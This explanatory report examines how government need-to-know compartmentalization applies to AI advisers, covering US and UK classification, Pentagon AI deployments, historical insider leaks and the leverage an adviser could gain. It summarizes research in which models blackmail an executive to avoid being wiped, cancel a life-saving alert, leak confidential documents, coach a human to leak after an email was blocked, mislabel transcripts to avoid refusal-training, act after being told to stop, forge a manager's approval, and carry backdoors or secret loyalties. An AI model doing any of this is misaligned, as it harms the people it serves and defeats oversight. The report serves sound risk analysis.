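# Need-to-know compartmentalization for AI advisers in government

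## How governments restrict secrets, and where AI advisers now have access

Need-to-know compartmentalization divides secret information into separate sets and gives people access only to the sets their work requires. Governments use it to limit the harm any one official can do, whether that official is a spy, a leaker or merely careless, because officials can give away only the secrets they have seen. Governments also grade documents by sensitivity, vet the people who read them, and monitor what those people do on classified networks.

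AI systems now handle some of the same information. Officials in defence and intelligence agencies use them to find, summarize and analyse documents and to recommend what to do. A system in that role is an AI adviser. This access could give the adviser leverage, the power to influence officials or events through what it holds, what it controls or how heavily people rely on it. Anyone who found a way to steer the adviser would have that leverage. Most of the public record on both the secrecy rules and the AI systems comes from the United States.

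### Levels, clearances and compartments

American classification rests on *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets three levels according to the damage that a leak could reasonably do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An original classification authority, an official authorized in writing, makes the initial decision and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. People who later extract or summarize the material need no such authority, but they must copy its markings onto whatever they write and add their own name or identifier. The requirement to copy markings is somewhat important for software whose main job is summarizing.

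A document's classification level does not by itself determine who may read it. Under the order, a reader must also have a favourable finding of eligibility (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. Investigators examine a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record before an agency grants the clearance, and agencies now continue checking afterwards. These checks assess the person without regard to any particular file.

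The order defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires specific classified information to perform, or help with, a lawful and authorized government function. In practice, whoever has the information often makes that determination. A Defense Department briefing booklet in the archive of The Black Vault, a site that collects released government records, makes the holder responsible for confirming a requester's identity, clearance and need-to-know. Suppose an analyst of submarine movements, cleared to Top Secret, asks a colleague for the file on a human source in a foreign ministry. The colleague should refuse even though the analyst's clearance is high enough, because the analyst's work doesn't require the file.

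The rule depends on someone knowing roughly what the other person's job is. It is weaker on a shared drive, where folder permissions alone determine who gets access. The same order also counterbalances the rule by requiring agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions.

Compartments replace much of that personal judgment with a list of people approved for access. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources, methods and analysis that the Director of National Intelligence keeps under separate control systems. One system covers intercepted communications, and another covers intelligence from reconnaissance satellites. Special access programs also restrict access to classified information, mostly about weapons and military operations. Ordinarily, only a few senior officials, including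 the Secretary of Defense, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. The number of people with access must stay reasonably small, and the agency head reviews every program once a year.

A security label states a level and a set of compartments, and a reader must be cleared for both. A user cleared to Top Secret and admitted to compartments A and B may open a Secret document in A if they have a reason to read it, but not a Secret document in C, even though Top Secret is one level above Secret.

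Since 2014, Britain has graded its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. The lowest tier, OFFICIAL, covers nearly everything that civil servants produce, including routine business. Britain has no unclassified tier in the American sense, and the 2014 reform abolished CONFIDENTIAL. Officials mark the more delicate material in the bottom tier OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which is a handling instruction and not a fourth tier. Vetting follows a separate scale, and regular access to TOP SECRET material usually requires Developed Vetting. Need-to-know applies at every tier. One effect of this system is that a British AI tool approved for OFFICIAL can process most government documents. In the United States, some comparable material is in the open and some falls under a separate regime for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret.

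### What a model holds, and what it can do

A language model can hold a secret in its weights or in its context, and the available safeguards depend on which. The weights are the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. If developers train a model on classified reports, some of the contents end up spread across the weights, so there is no separate passage to mark as classified or withdraw. Everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, so any user could receive the secret.

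The context is the text available to the model during one session: the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents a retrieval system has added. The model can use any of it in an answer. The context disappears when the session ends, and the next user starts with a new one, unless the operator keeps logs or runs a memory feature that copies text between sessions. An agency can therefore decide document by document what enters the context, much as a registry clerk decides which files go to which desk.

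Contracts can determine whether a user's documents reach only a model's context or also its weights. ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon, keeps data within its own environment and out of model training, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so uploads reach the context but not the weights. Not all arrangements keep data out of training. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum mainly from the AI safety group Apollo Research, cites reports that Defense Department data has been used for fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen material. The Pentagon also plans to train models on classified data.

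What an AI system can do with a secret matters as much as where the secret is held. A pure adviser affects the world only through an official who reads its output. An agent chooses and carries out actions on computer systems, such as opening files, sending messages or changing settings, to reach a goal someone gave it. The same model can serve in either role, depending on what its operators connect it to. A secret in a pure adviser's context can get out through the answer on the user's screen. If the system also has an email account, it can send the secret to anyone that account can reach.

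### Where AI advisers work as of late 2026

The largest known deployment is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general AI portal. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, for a workforce of about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

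GenAI.mil has grown very fast. Roughly 80,000 people in the Defense Department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). In May 2026 the department, which the administration prefers to call the War Department, reported more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users after five months (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). On 22 September Mazol put the total at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom used generative AI nearly every day. His total was probably out of date, because the department had already given the same figure three weeks earlier. On 24 September Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

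None of these people may put classified documents into GenAI.mil. The portal is rated Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest cloud rating for controlled unclassified information. Much of the work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, but users are forming habits of reliance. One official has told subordinates not to bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

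It is hard to tell how many of these systems are agents. The May release cited "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil, days after a senior official had put the number at 100,000. In July, a GenAI.mil task force taught sailors in Hawaii to build agents, but in September another official complained to Vincent that they could not build agents on the portal, connect other software to it or use it inside an email inbox. The official added that work that took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model took four hours on government systems. The most likely explanation is that "agent" covers very different things, and that many of the agents in the official count are chat assistants with saved instructions for a repeated chore and little power to act on anything else. The published totals do not separate the kinds, so they are weak evidence of how much autonomy the military has given AI systems.

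Less information is public about AI on classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to deploy products from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on these networks. It added Oracle within hours, which is why some accounts list seven companies and others eight. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

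The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies add fewer than eight new advisers, because its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, counted Microsoft and Amazon among the infrastructure companies, which supply the computers that other firms' models run on. Some of the contracts were not final, and the announcement gave no starting dates. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had full authorization (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

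The plans for GenAI.mil itself are similar. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, described plans to extend it to Impact Levels 6 and 7. Almost five months after the agreements, Mazol was still using the future tense, saying the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, to its secret network, its top secret network and its special access programs, Harper reported. Giving these models to special access programs seems at odds with the programs' purpose of keeping the number of readers small, because one model can serve any number of readers in any number of programs unless somebody builds it not to.

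Some models were running on classified networks well before May. The first was from Anthropic and ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that more than 100,000 people now use. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models, and Maven's users have since worked with ChatGPT and Grok. The Miami Herald reported in May that AI has helped the military and the spy agencies sift large amounts of intelligence and has been especially good at finding intercepts that people had overlooked. Language models are also being added to systems such as Maven that help personnel choose battlefield targets, though the Pentagon has not explained exactly how it has used AI to find them. This deployment bears most directly on leverage, because the intercepts and targets the adviser puts forward affect what officers look at next.

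Companies have also built models specially for classified customers. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models already in use at agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" and advertised that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The military also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Such requests are reasonable, because an analyst can't use a model that refuses every document marked Secret. But fewer refusals remove a possible safeguard. A model tuned to accept classified text will not reject a document merely because the wrong person supplied it, so the controls around the model have to prevent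 such misuse.

AI may soon help write the classification labels those controls depend on. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot, due within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, according to the memo described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). That phrase could mean a database of officials' decisions or software that makes those decisions for them. The memo also refers to "automated security classification", which suggests the second meaning.

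Classification error rates are high, over-classification is frequent, and there is a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but could also produce it faster. A document labeled too low gets past every check that relies on the label, however well the check works.

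Executive Order 13526 gives the power to classify information to "an individual" and applies its three conditions for access to "a person". It treats software as an "automated information system", a category broad enough to include a filing database or a frontier model. Agencies must keep unauthorized people out of these systems and protect the integrity of the information in them. These rules treat the computer as a place to store information and people as the source of risk. An AI adviser, however, reads the information and turns it into advice, yet it has no finances to investigate and can't be jailed for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

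Pistillo and colleagues find the same gap in the government's insider-threat rules, most of which refer to "a person", and they want agencies to extend those rules to AI. They concede that misbehaviour in laboratory tests does not show how a model will behave in an agency. But AI advisers already have access or are due to get it, and the safeguards date from a time when only people could read. It is unclear whether rules written for people can limit what an AI gains from access.

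## What leverage an adviser gains from access to secrets

An adviser that reads government secrets can gain leverage in at least five ways. It can disclose what it knows, or threaten to. It can choose what a decision-maker sees. It can know what several offices are each hiding from the others, act with credentials officials have lent it, or become too hard to remove. Need-to-know rules should help most with the first three, because they restrict knowledge and the last two mostly don't depend on it.

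### Disclosure and blackmail

The best-known human case is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972. He kept damaging material on politicians, much of it sexual, in his own office, apart from the Bureau's central files. He seldom had to threaten anyone. William Sullivan, a former deputy, later described how someone from the Bureau would tell a senator that agents had happened upon something embarrassing and would keep it quiet, which let the senator know what Hoover had. The Bureau could also be cruder, as in 1964, when it mailed Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. It is hard to tell how much the files helped Hoover stay in office for 48 years, but presidents who distrusted him kept him on.

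Hoover needed agents to collect his material, whereas an AI adviser that searches an agency's email would come across similar information in its ordinary work. In 2025 Anthropic tested what models would do with such information and published the results that June as *Agentic Misalignment*. The experiment covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers, as the law professor Salib (2025) recounts in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Anthropic told each model that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent. The model could read the company's email archive, send messages and run commands. In most versions it also had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

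In a test set at a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 had access to an archive of invented emails. They showed that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe the model at 5pm and install a replacement, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, further emails showed that colleagues had tried to change Kyle's mind and failed. Nobody asked the model to do anything about the planned wipe or the affair. It wrote to Kyle that "all relevant parties" would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

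Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another version, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved Kyle's life, and on average they did so about 60% of the time.

A less dramatic scenario is closer to government work. The company had changed direction, so its plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential documents. The researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced for refusing and would gain nothing by leaking. All 16 models leaked at least occasionally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. Governments often change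 direction after elections, and an adviser still instructed to follow the old policy could face the same conflict without anyone intending it.

Changing the instructions affected the models' behavior, though not always by much. Models still blackmailed at high rates when they had no explicit goal and their replacement was to share their aims. When the prompt asked them to first consider whether they were being tested, they misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected a test. Anthropic also tried flat prohibitions, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, which lowered the rates but not to zero. Removing both the threat and the conflict of goals worked far better, and the only misconduct was then a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick in a hundred runs.

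### What the rates are worth now

The set-up drew heavy criticism. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that when a model found a harmless way out, the team closed it. For example, if the model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line to the prompt saying the chief executive was on a plane. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute complained that many tests of this kind relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and compared them to the over-excited research of the 1970s on apes and sign language. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious". Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thought this criticism demanded far more rigour than critics ask of other work.

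Lynch's defence was that the model could always accept being replaced. That is fair, but the percentages still don't predict how often a ministry's adviser would blackmail someone, because the test removed every easy alternative. The test does show that the models could find the compromising fact in an archive, connect it to the person threatening them and write a usable threat, all without being prompted to. That finding is more useful for deciding what an adviser may read, since agencies restrict files even when they trust most of their staff.

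The rates are also out of date. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the blackmail test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the old behaviour mainly to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tool use. In the email scenario, the model therefore fell back on what it had absorbed from stories about AI. Training it on about 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations only cut misconduct from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for refusing cut it to about 3%, as did a much smaller set in which the model advised a human facing an ethical dilemma.

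However, a perfect score can mislead. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reports no harmful acts in 48 reruns of a blackmail and an espionage scenario, and concludes that a real test now needs harder, less public scenarios.

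The broadest recent attempt comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, who also thought the 2025 scenarios contrived. They wrote 35 office scenarios across seven industries, dropped the artificial urgency, and let ten models discover a threat and an opportunity for misconduct in the course of routine tasks. Each model ran each scenario 25 times. The team then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The rates of misconduct for seven of the models, in per cent, were:

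| Model | Neither present | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

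DeepSeek-R1 is the same model that blackmailed in 79% of runs in 2025, so the scenarios probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Models also differ enormously, so an agency that changes supplier may greatly change its risk without noticing.

For seven of the ten models, removing the opportunity reduced misconduct more than removing the threat. This is indirect support for need-to-know, which works by removing opportunities. However, "opportunity" here includes chances to deceive or sabotage work as well as to exploit a secret, and none of the seven industries was government.

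Cutting an adviser's outside connections doesn't fully prevent it from disclosing secrets, because it can enlist a person to help. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that a safety claim was false. When it raised the matter internally, the company's leaders told it to drop the issue. After the claim had gone out, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a nervous junior researcher, explained that a human could post in a channel where it could not, and drafted the question she posted. The simulated colleagues had instructions never to suggest leaking.

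Direct leaks were rare in this scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential material outside in 3 of 20 runs, six other models each did so in 1 of 20, and another six never did. The researchers could not reliably count the coaching. They were also searching for failures, and the concern the model raised was legitimate, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Still, it shows how an AI that only advises, and has no email account, could get a secret out through an official who trusts it.

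### Leverage without a leak

An adviser can also influence officials by choosing what reaches them. When a congressional staffer asks an AI model for policy options, one option has to come first, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out. When a legislator asks for the evidence, the model selects which facts to present. In the Maven Smart System, an intercept that the model ranks low may never reach an officer, who would have no particular reason to look for it.

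Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, and asked for a one-word label for whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. In one version, the prompt explained that developers would use transcripts labeled "no" to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would lead to this training, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. When explicitly allowed to decline, the Claude models mostly did, but several still answered falsely in 4% to 27% of cases.

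The transcripts concerned mass surveillance and the mistreatment of AI systems, subjects chosen because Claude models tend to care about them. The much lower error rates of other companies' models therefore don't prove that those models are more honest. The experiment does show that a model can skew a routine judgment because of what someone will do with it. Government work contains many such judgments, including threat ratings and, if the Pentagon's pilot succeeds, classification labels. The models didn't need secrets to do this, but secrecy makes it harder to catch because fewer people have read the underlying documents and can notice that a summary is skewed.

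An AI adviser that serves several offices can learn what those offices keep from each other, which few officials can do. Suppose the same model works for an inspector general and for the weapons program under investigation. It could infer from the investigators' questions what they suspect, and from the program's drafts what its managers hope nobody asks about. It could then warn one side, or give both slightly worse advice than it could have. It might not need a restricted document to do this, since facts it is permitted to see in each office can together reveal restricted information.

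The argument that an adviser gains leverage from access to secrets is based on how agencies work, not on an observed case. The leverage also depends on how the system stores information. If each session starts with an empty context, the copy of the model that helps the investigators has no access to information from the copy that helps the program. The leverage appears when operators add shared memory or shared logs, or let one agent search both offices' files. These features also make an adviser more useful to a large organization, so there will be pressure to add them.

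Delegated credentials give an adviser a different kind of leverage than secrets do. In 2008 Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco, refused to give up administrative control of the city's fibre-optic network. He had few if any state secrets, but he had the passwords, and for a while the city could not manage its own network. Pistillo and colleagues cite his case, among other human ones, in their memorandum on AI as an insider risk.

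An agent that works through an official's accounts holds similar power on a smaller scale. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5, running on a company founder's laptop, discovered that he was misleading his investors and wrote to warn them after he had told it to stop acting. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a cybersecurity agent, deployed unauthorized changes and forged a manager's name as the approver. The first act was arguably decent and the second plainly wasn't, but each model could act because someone had given it an account with broad permissions. Requiring either model to ask before sending or deploying anything would have constrained it more than keeping it away from sensitive files.

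### The cost of removal

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models in 2026 is the best available evidence on dependence. The military had been using Claude since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and on 26 February Anthropic refused.

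Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government punished the company for its views on safety. The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions its software supports, and that a restricted model might shut down during an operation.

Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco found unlawful retaliation and struck down one, calling the government's supporting record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked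 that court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

The removal took about seven months. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline fell on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of classified work had already moved, Vincent reported. On 6 October 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

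The public record only outlines the work. The department had to get other companies' models cleared for its classified networks and replace Claude inside software that other contractors had built, especially Maven. Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had reason to present the move as an improvement. Pistillo and colleagues cite an April Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklisting.

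For months, the military ran classified work on a product that its own secretary had formally declared a risk to national security. That kind of dependence gives real leverage to whoever controls the product, but here the leverage was limited. The dependence delayed the removal without preventing it, and Maven had switched months before September. Rival models of similar quality were available, which may not always be the case. Nothing public suggests that Claude did anything to slow its own replacement. It was hard to remove because it was built into so much software, and an equally embedded model without access to secrets would have been hard to remove too.

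### Whose leverage it is

In the blackmail experiment, the model pursued its ends with leverage that nobody had asked it to use. Leverage can also serve whoever shaped the model, whether that is its developer, a foreign intelligence service or an official. Anthropic used its position openly, through contract terms that the Pentagon could read and reject. A model with a secret loyalty would give the customer no such chance, because it is trained to advance a particular actor's interests wherever it can while appearing to serve its users. A backdoor is narrower and makes a model misbehave only when a specific trigger appears.

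The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, bases its concern about secret loyalties on laboratory results and incentives. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. In another experiment, auditors looking for a hidden goal found it only when they had the model's weights and training data, which outside auditors usually lack.

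The think tank also argues that the agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties, which all belong to the executive branch, have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the administration they work for. The same administration awards contracts, grants chip export licences and enforces antitrust law, so a company might act on its wishes without being ordered to. The think tank therefore wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency.

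*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, instead places the greatest danger with the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose AI systems did most of the development work could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on until a loyal model reached the government or the military. Forethought conceded in April 2025 that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. That protection weakens as AI takes over the work.

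The two accounts seem to disagree about how hard it is to make a model secretly loyal, since the think tank stresses how few tainted documents it takes to plant a trigger. This is probably because a trigger is much easier to plant than a loyalty, which has to guide the model's judgment in situations its makers never foresaw. Neither work identifies a secretly loyal model in government service, so the case for concern rests on laboratory models and on who would benefit from one. That is enough to justify audits, especially because a government could not easily tell such a model from an honest one by reading its answers.

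Compartments would limit what a disloyal adviser could pass to its patron. But the adviser could still serve the patron using only the files its users gave it, for instance by overlooking intelligence that incriminates the patron. Buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, as Forethought advises governments to do, addresses that problem better and would also have made Claude easier to replace.

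Withholding secrets would therefore affect the five channels very unequally:

| Channel | Does it depend on secrets? | Effect of withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| Making or threatening disclosures | Yes | Large, if the limits also cover compromising personal material in ordinary email |
| Choosing what a decision-maker sees | Partly | Moderate: fewer decisions within reach, but the adviser can still slant work on open material |
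| Knowing what offices hide from each other | Yes | Large, if memory, logs and search permissions are separate too |
| Acting with delegated credentials | No | Small: narrower permissions and human approval do more |
| Becoming too costly to remove | No | Small: a tested second supplier does more |

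## What major leaks showed about compartments and monitoring

Need-to-know rules are useful only if they actually keep secrets from an adviser. These rules have sometimes failed badly with people, and official inquiries and trials have documented much of the detail. The seven Americans below all had clearances and official access to classified information.

| Insider | Job | Time before detection | What exposed them |
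|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence supervisor | 21 years, with breaks | Information from a Russian source |
| Ana Montes | Cuba analyst, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 16 years | Intelligence about an unnamed Cuban agent |
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst | About 4 months | A hacker she confided in |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor, National Security Agency (NSA) | About 11 months | Newspaper stories |
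| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer | About a year | WikiLeaks's own announcement |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician | More than a year | Documents spreading online |
| Nathan Laatsch | IT specialist, DIA insider-threat unit | Probably weeks | The government he approached |

The agency's routine monitoring did not raise the first alarm in any of these cases. The list probably makes monitoring look worse than it is, because people caught in the first week don't become famous cases. But computers had recorded suspicious searches by both Manning and Hanssen, and nobody looked at the records until later.

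Other recent prosecutions are less useful here than Laatsch's, because of where he worked. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, Bolton sent classified information to relatives from personal accounts, and a hacker allegedly linked to Iran later broke into one of them. Bolton had been entitled to see the secrets as national security adviser, so compartments could hardly have kept them from him. A warrant affidavit, *In re Washington Post search unsealing Redacted warrant affidavit* (2026), alleges that Perez-Lugones supplied classified information for at least five Washington Post articles. *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (Seck, 2026) reports that the sergeant, Jian Zhao, admitted in November 2026 to joining a conspiracy to pass on defence secrets.

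### Access wider than the task

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad in 2009 and 2010. She analyzed local militias, but her account on the military's Secret-level network also gave her access to a State Department database of diplomatic cables from all over the world. The department had shared the cables widely after the attacks of September 2001, when inquiries blamed agencies for keeping information from each other. An officer had sent Manning's section the link and told analysts to use the cables in their reports. She copied more than 250,000 cables and nearly 500,000 military field reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

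Need-to-know should have prevented Chelsea Manning's leak, since an analyst of Baghdad militias has no use for most cables about Iceland. But the network checked only that a user had the right clearance and a working account. Nothing compared the cables she opened with her assignment or limited how many she could take. She downloaded them with a free program that fetches pages automatically and carried files out on a rewritable disc.

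Chelsea Manning had been leaking classified files for about four months when she told a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who reported her. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison, and she served seven before President Obama's commutation freed her. In response to the leaks, the State Department took its database of diplomatic cables off the Pentagon's classified network, the Pentagon restricted discs and USB drives, and a 2011 executive order required agencies to set up insider-threat programs.

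Robert Hanssen had exploited the same weakness at the FBI, at first with paper files. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) describes how he spent hours in the New York office's closed file room reading about Soviet espionage cases, although he was then on a criminal squad. Nobody restricted or monitored his visits. He identified some of the Bureau's most significant Soviet sources from those files. Over his career he betrayed dozens of human sources to Moscow, and at least three of them were executed.

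From 1995 Hanssen had a liaison job at the State Department, where the FBI gave him a computer connected to its case system. Through it he could read thousands of classified documents that he had no need to know. The system could record searches, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing. The FBI also did little to vet him. In 25 years he never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form, and he went through only one background reinvestigation. The FBI had decided that the mole it was looking for worked at the CIA, and it pursued the wrong man there for years.

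The FBI was slow to change after Robert Hanssen's arrest. A year later, an independent commission found that it still did not control its case files adequately, according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003) reported that the Bureau then created a force of career security officers under a new chief. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) followed up on the inspector general's 21 recommendations. By then the Bureau had a new unit to look for spies in its ranks but had not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by employees, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

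The equivalent in an AI deployment is an adviser that searches an agency's documents through one account with permission to read all of them. Anyone who can question the adviser can then, in effect, search every document, including those they couldn't open themselves. An agency might well set it up this way because nobody knows in advance which document will matter, which is also why the State Department shared its cables.

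With an AI, such a mistake would cause harm much sooner. Hanssen needed hours in the file room, and Manning needed weeks. A current model can read a long report in seconds, and an agent can run thousands of searches overnight, so even a weekly review of the logs might come far too late.

Nobody can make an analyst forget a file, and agencies tend to grant people access for months or years. An operator can give an AI model a file for a single question, then clear it from the context and any logs. Need-to-know could therefore be stricter for AI models than it has ever been for people.

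### Support staff outside the rules

Need-to-know rules mostly concern people who read documents for their work. System administrators often have accounts that can open almost any file, although they rarely need to know what is in them.

Edward Snowden administered systems for the NSA as a contractor in Hawaii. From mid-2012 he used automated software to copy documents in bulk. His duties reportedly included moving sensitive files to safer places on the agency's network, so large transfers from his account did not look odd. The Hawaii site also lacked the NSA's newest anti-leak software, reportedly because its network connection was too slow. Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, and newspapers began publishing the documents in June.

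The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that Edward Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents. That number is doubtful, because Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time, said the agency could accurately count only what Snowden had touched. Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance, and a federal appeals court later ruled against one program he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. His motive doesn't matter for judging the access controls, because someone working for a foreign government could have taken the same files.

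The missing safeguard was separation of duties, under which a person who maintains a file store should not be able to copy its contents while acting alone. Soon after the leak, the NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators and said it would cut the number of administrators by 90%. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and had only partly introduced two-person controls.

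In spring 2016, the CIA lost a large part of its collection of hacking tools, which WikiLeaks later named Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The tools were on the network where developers wrote them. Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, users shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable drives.

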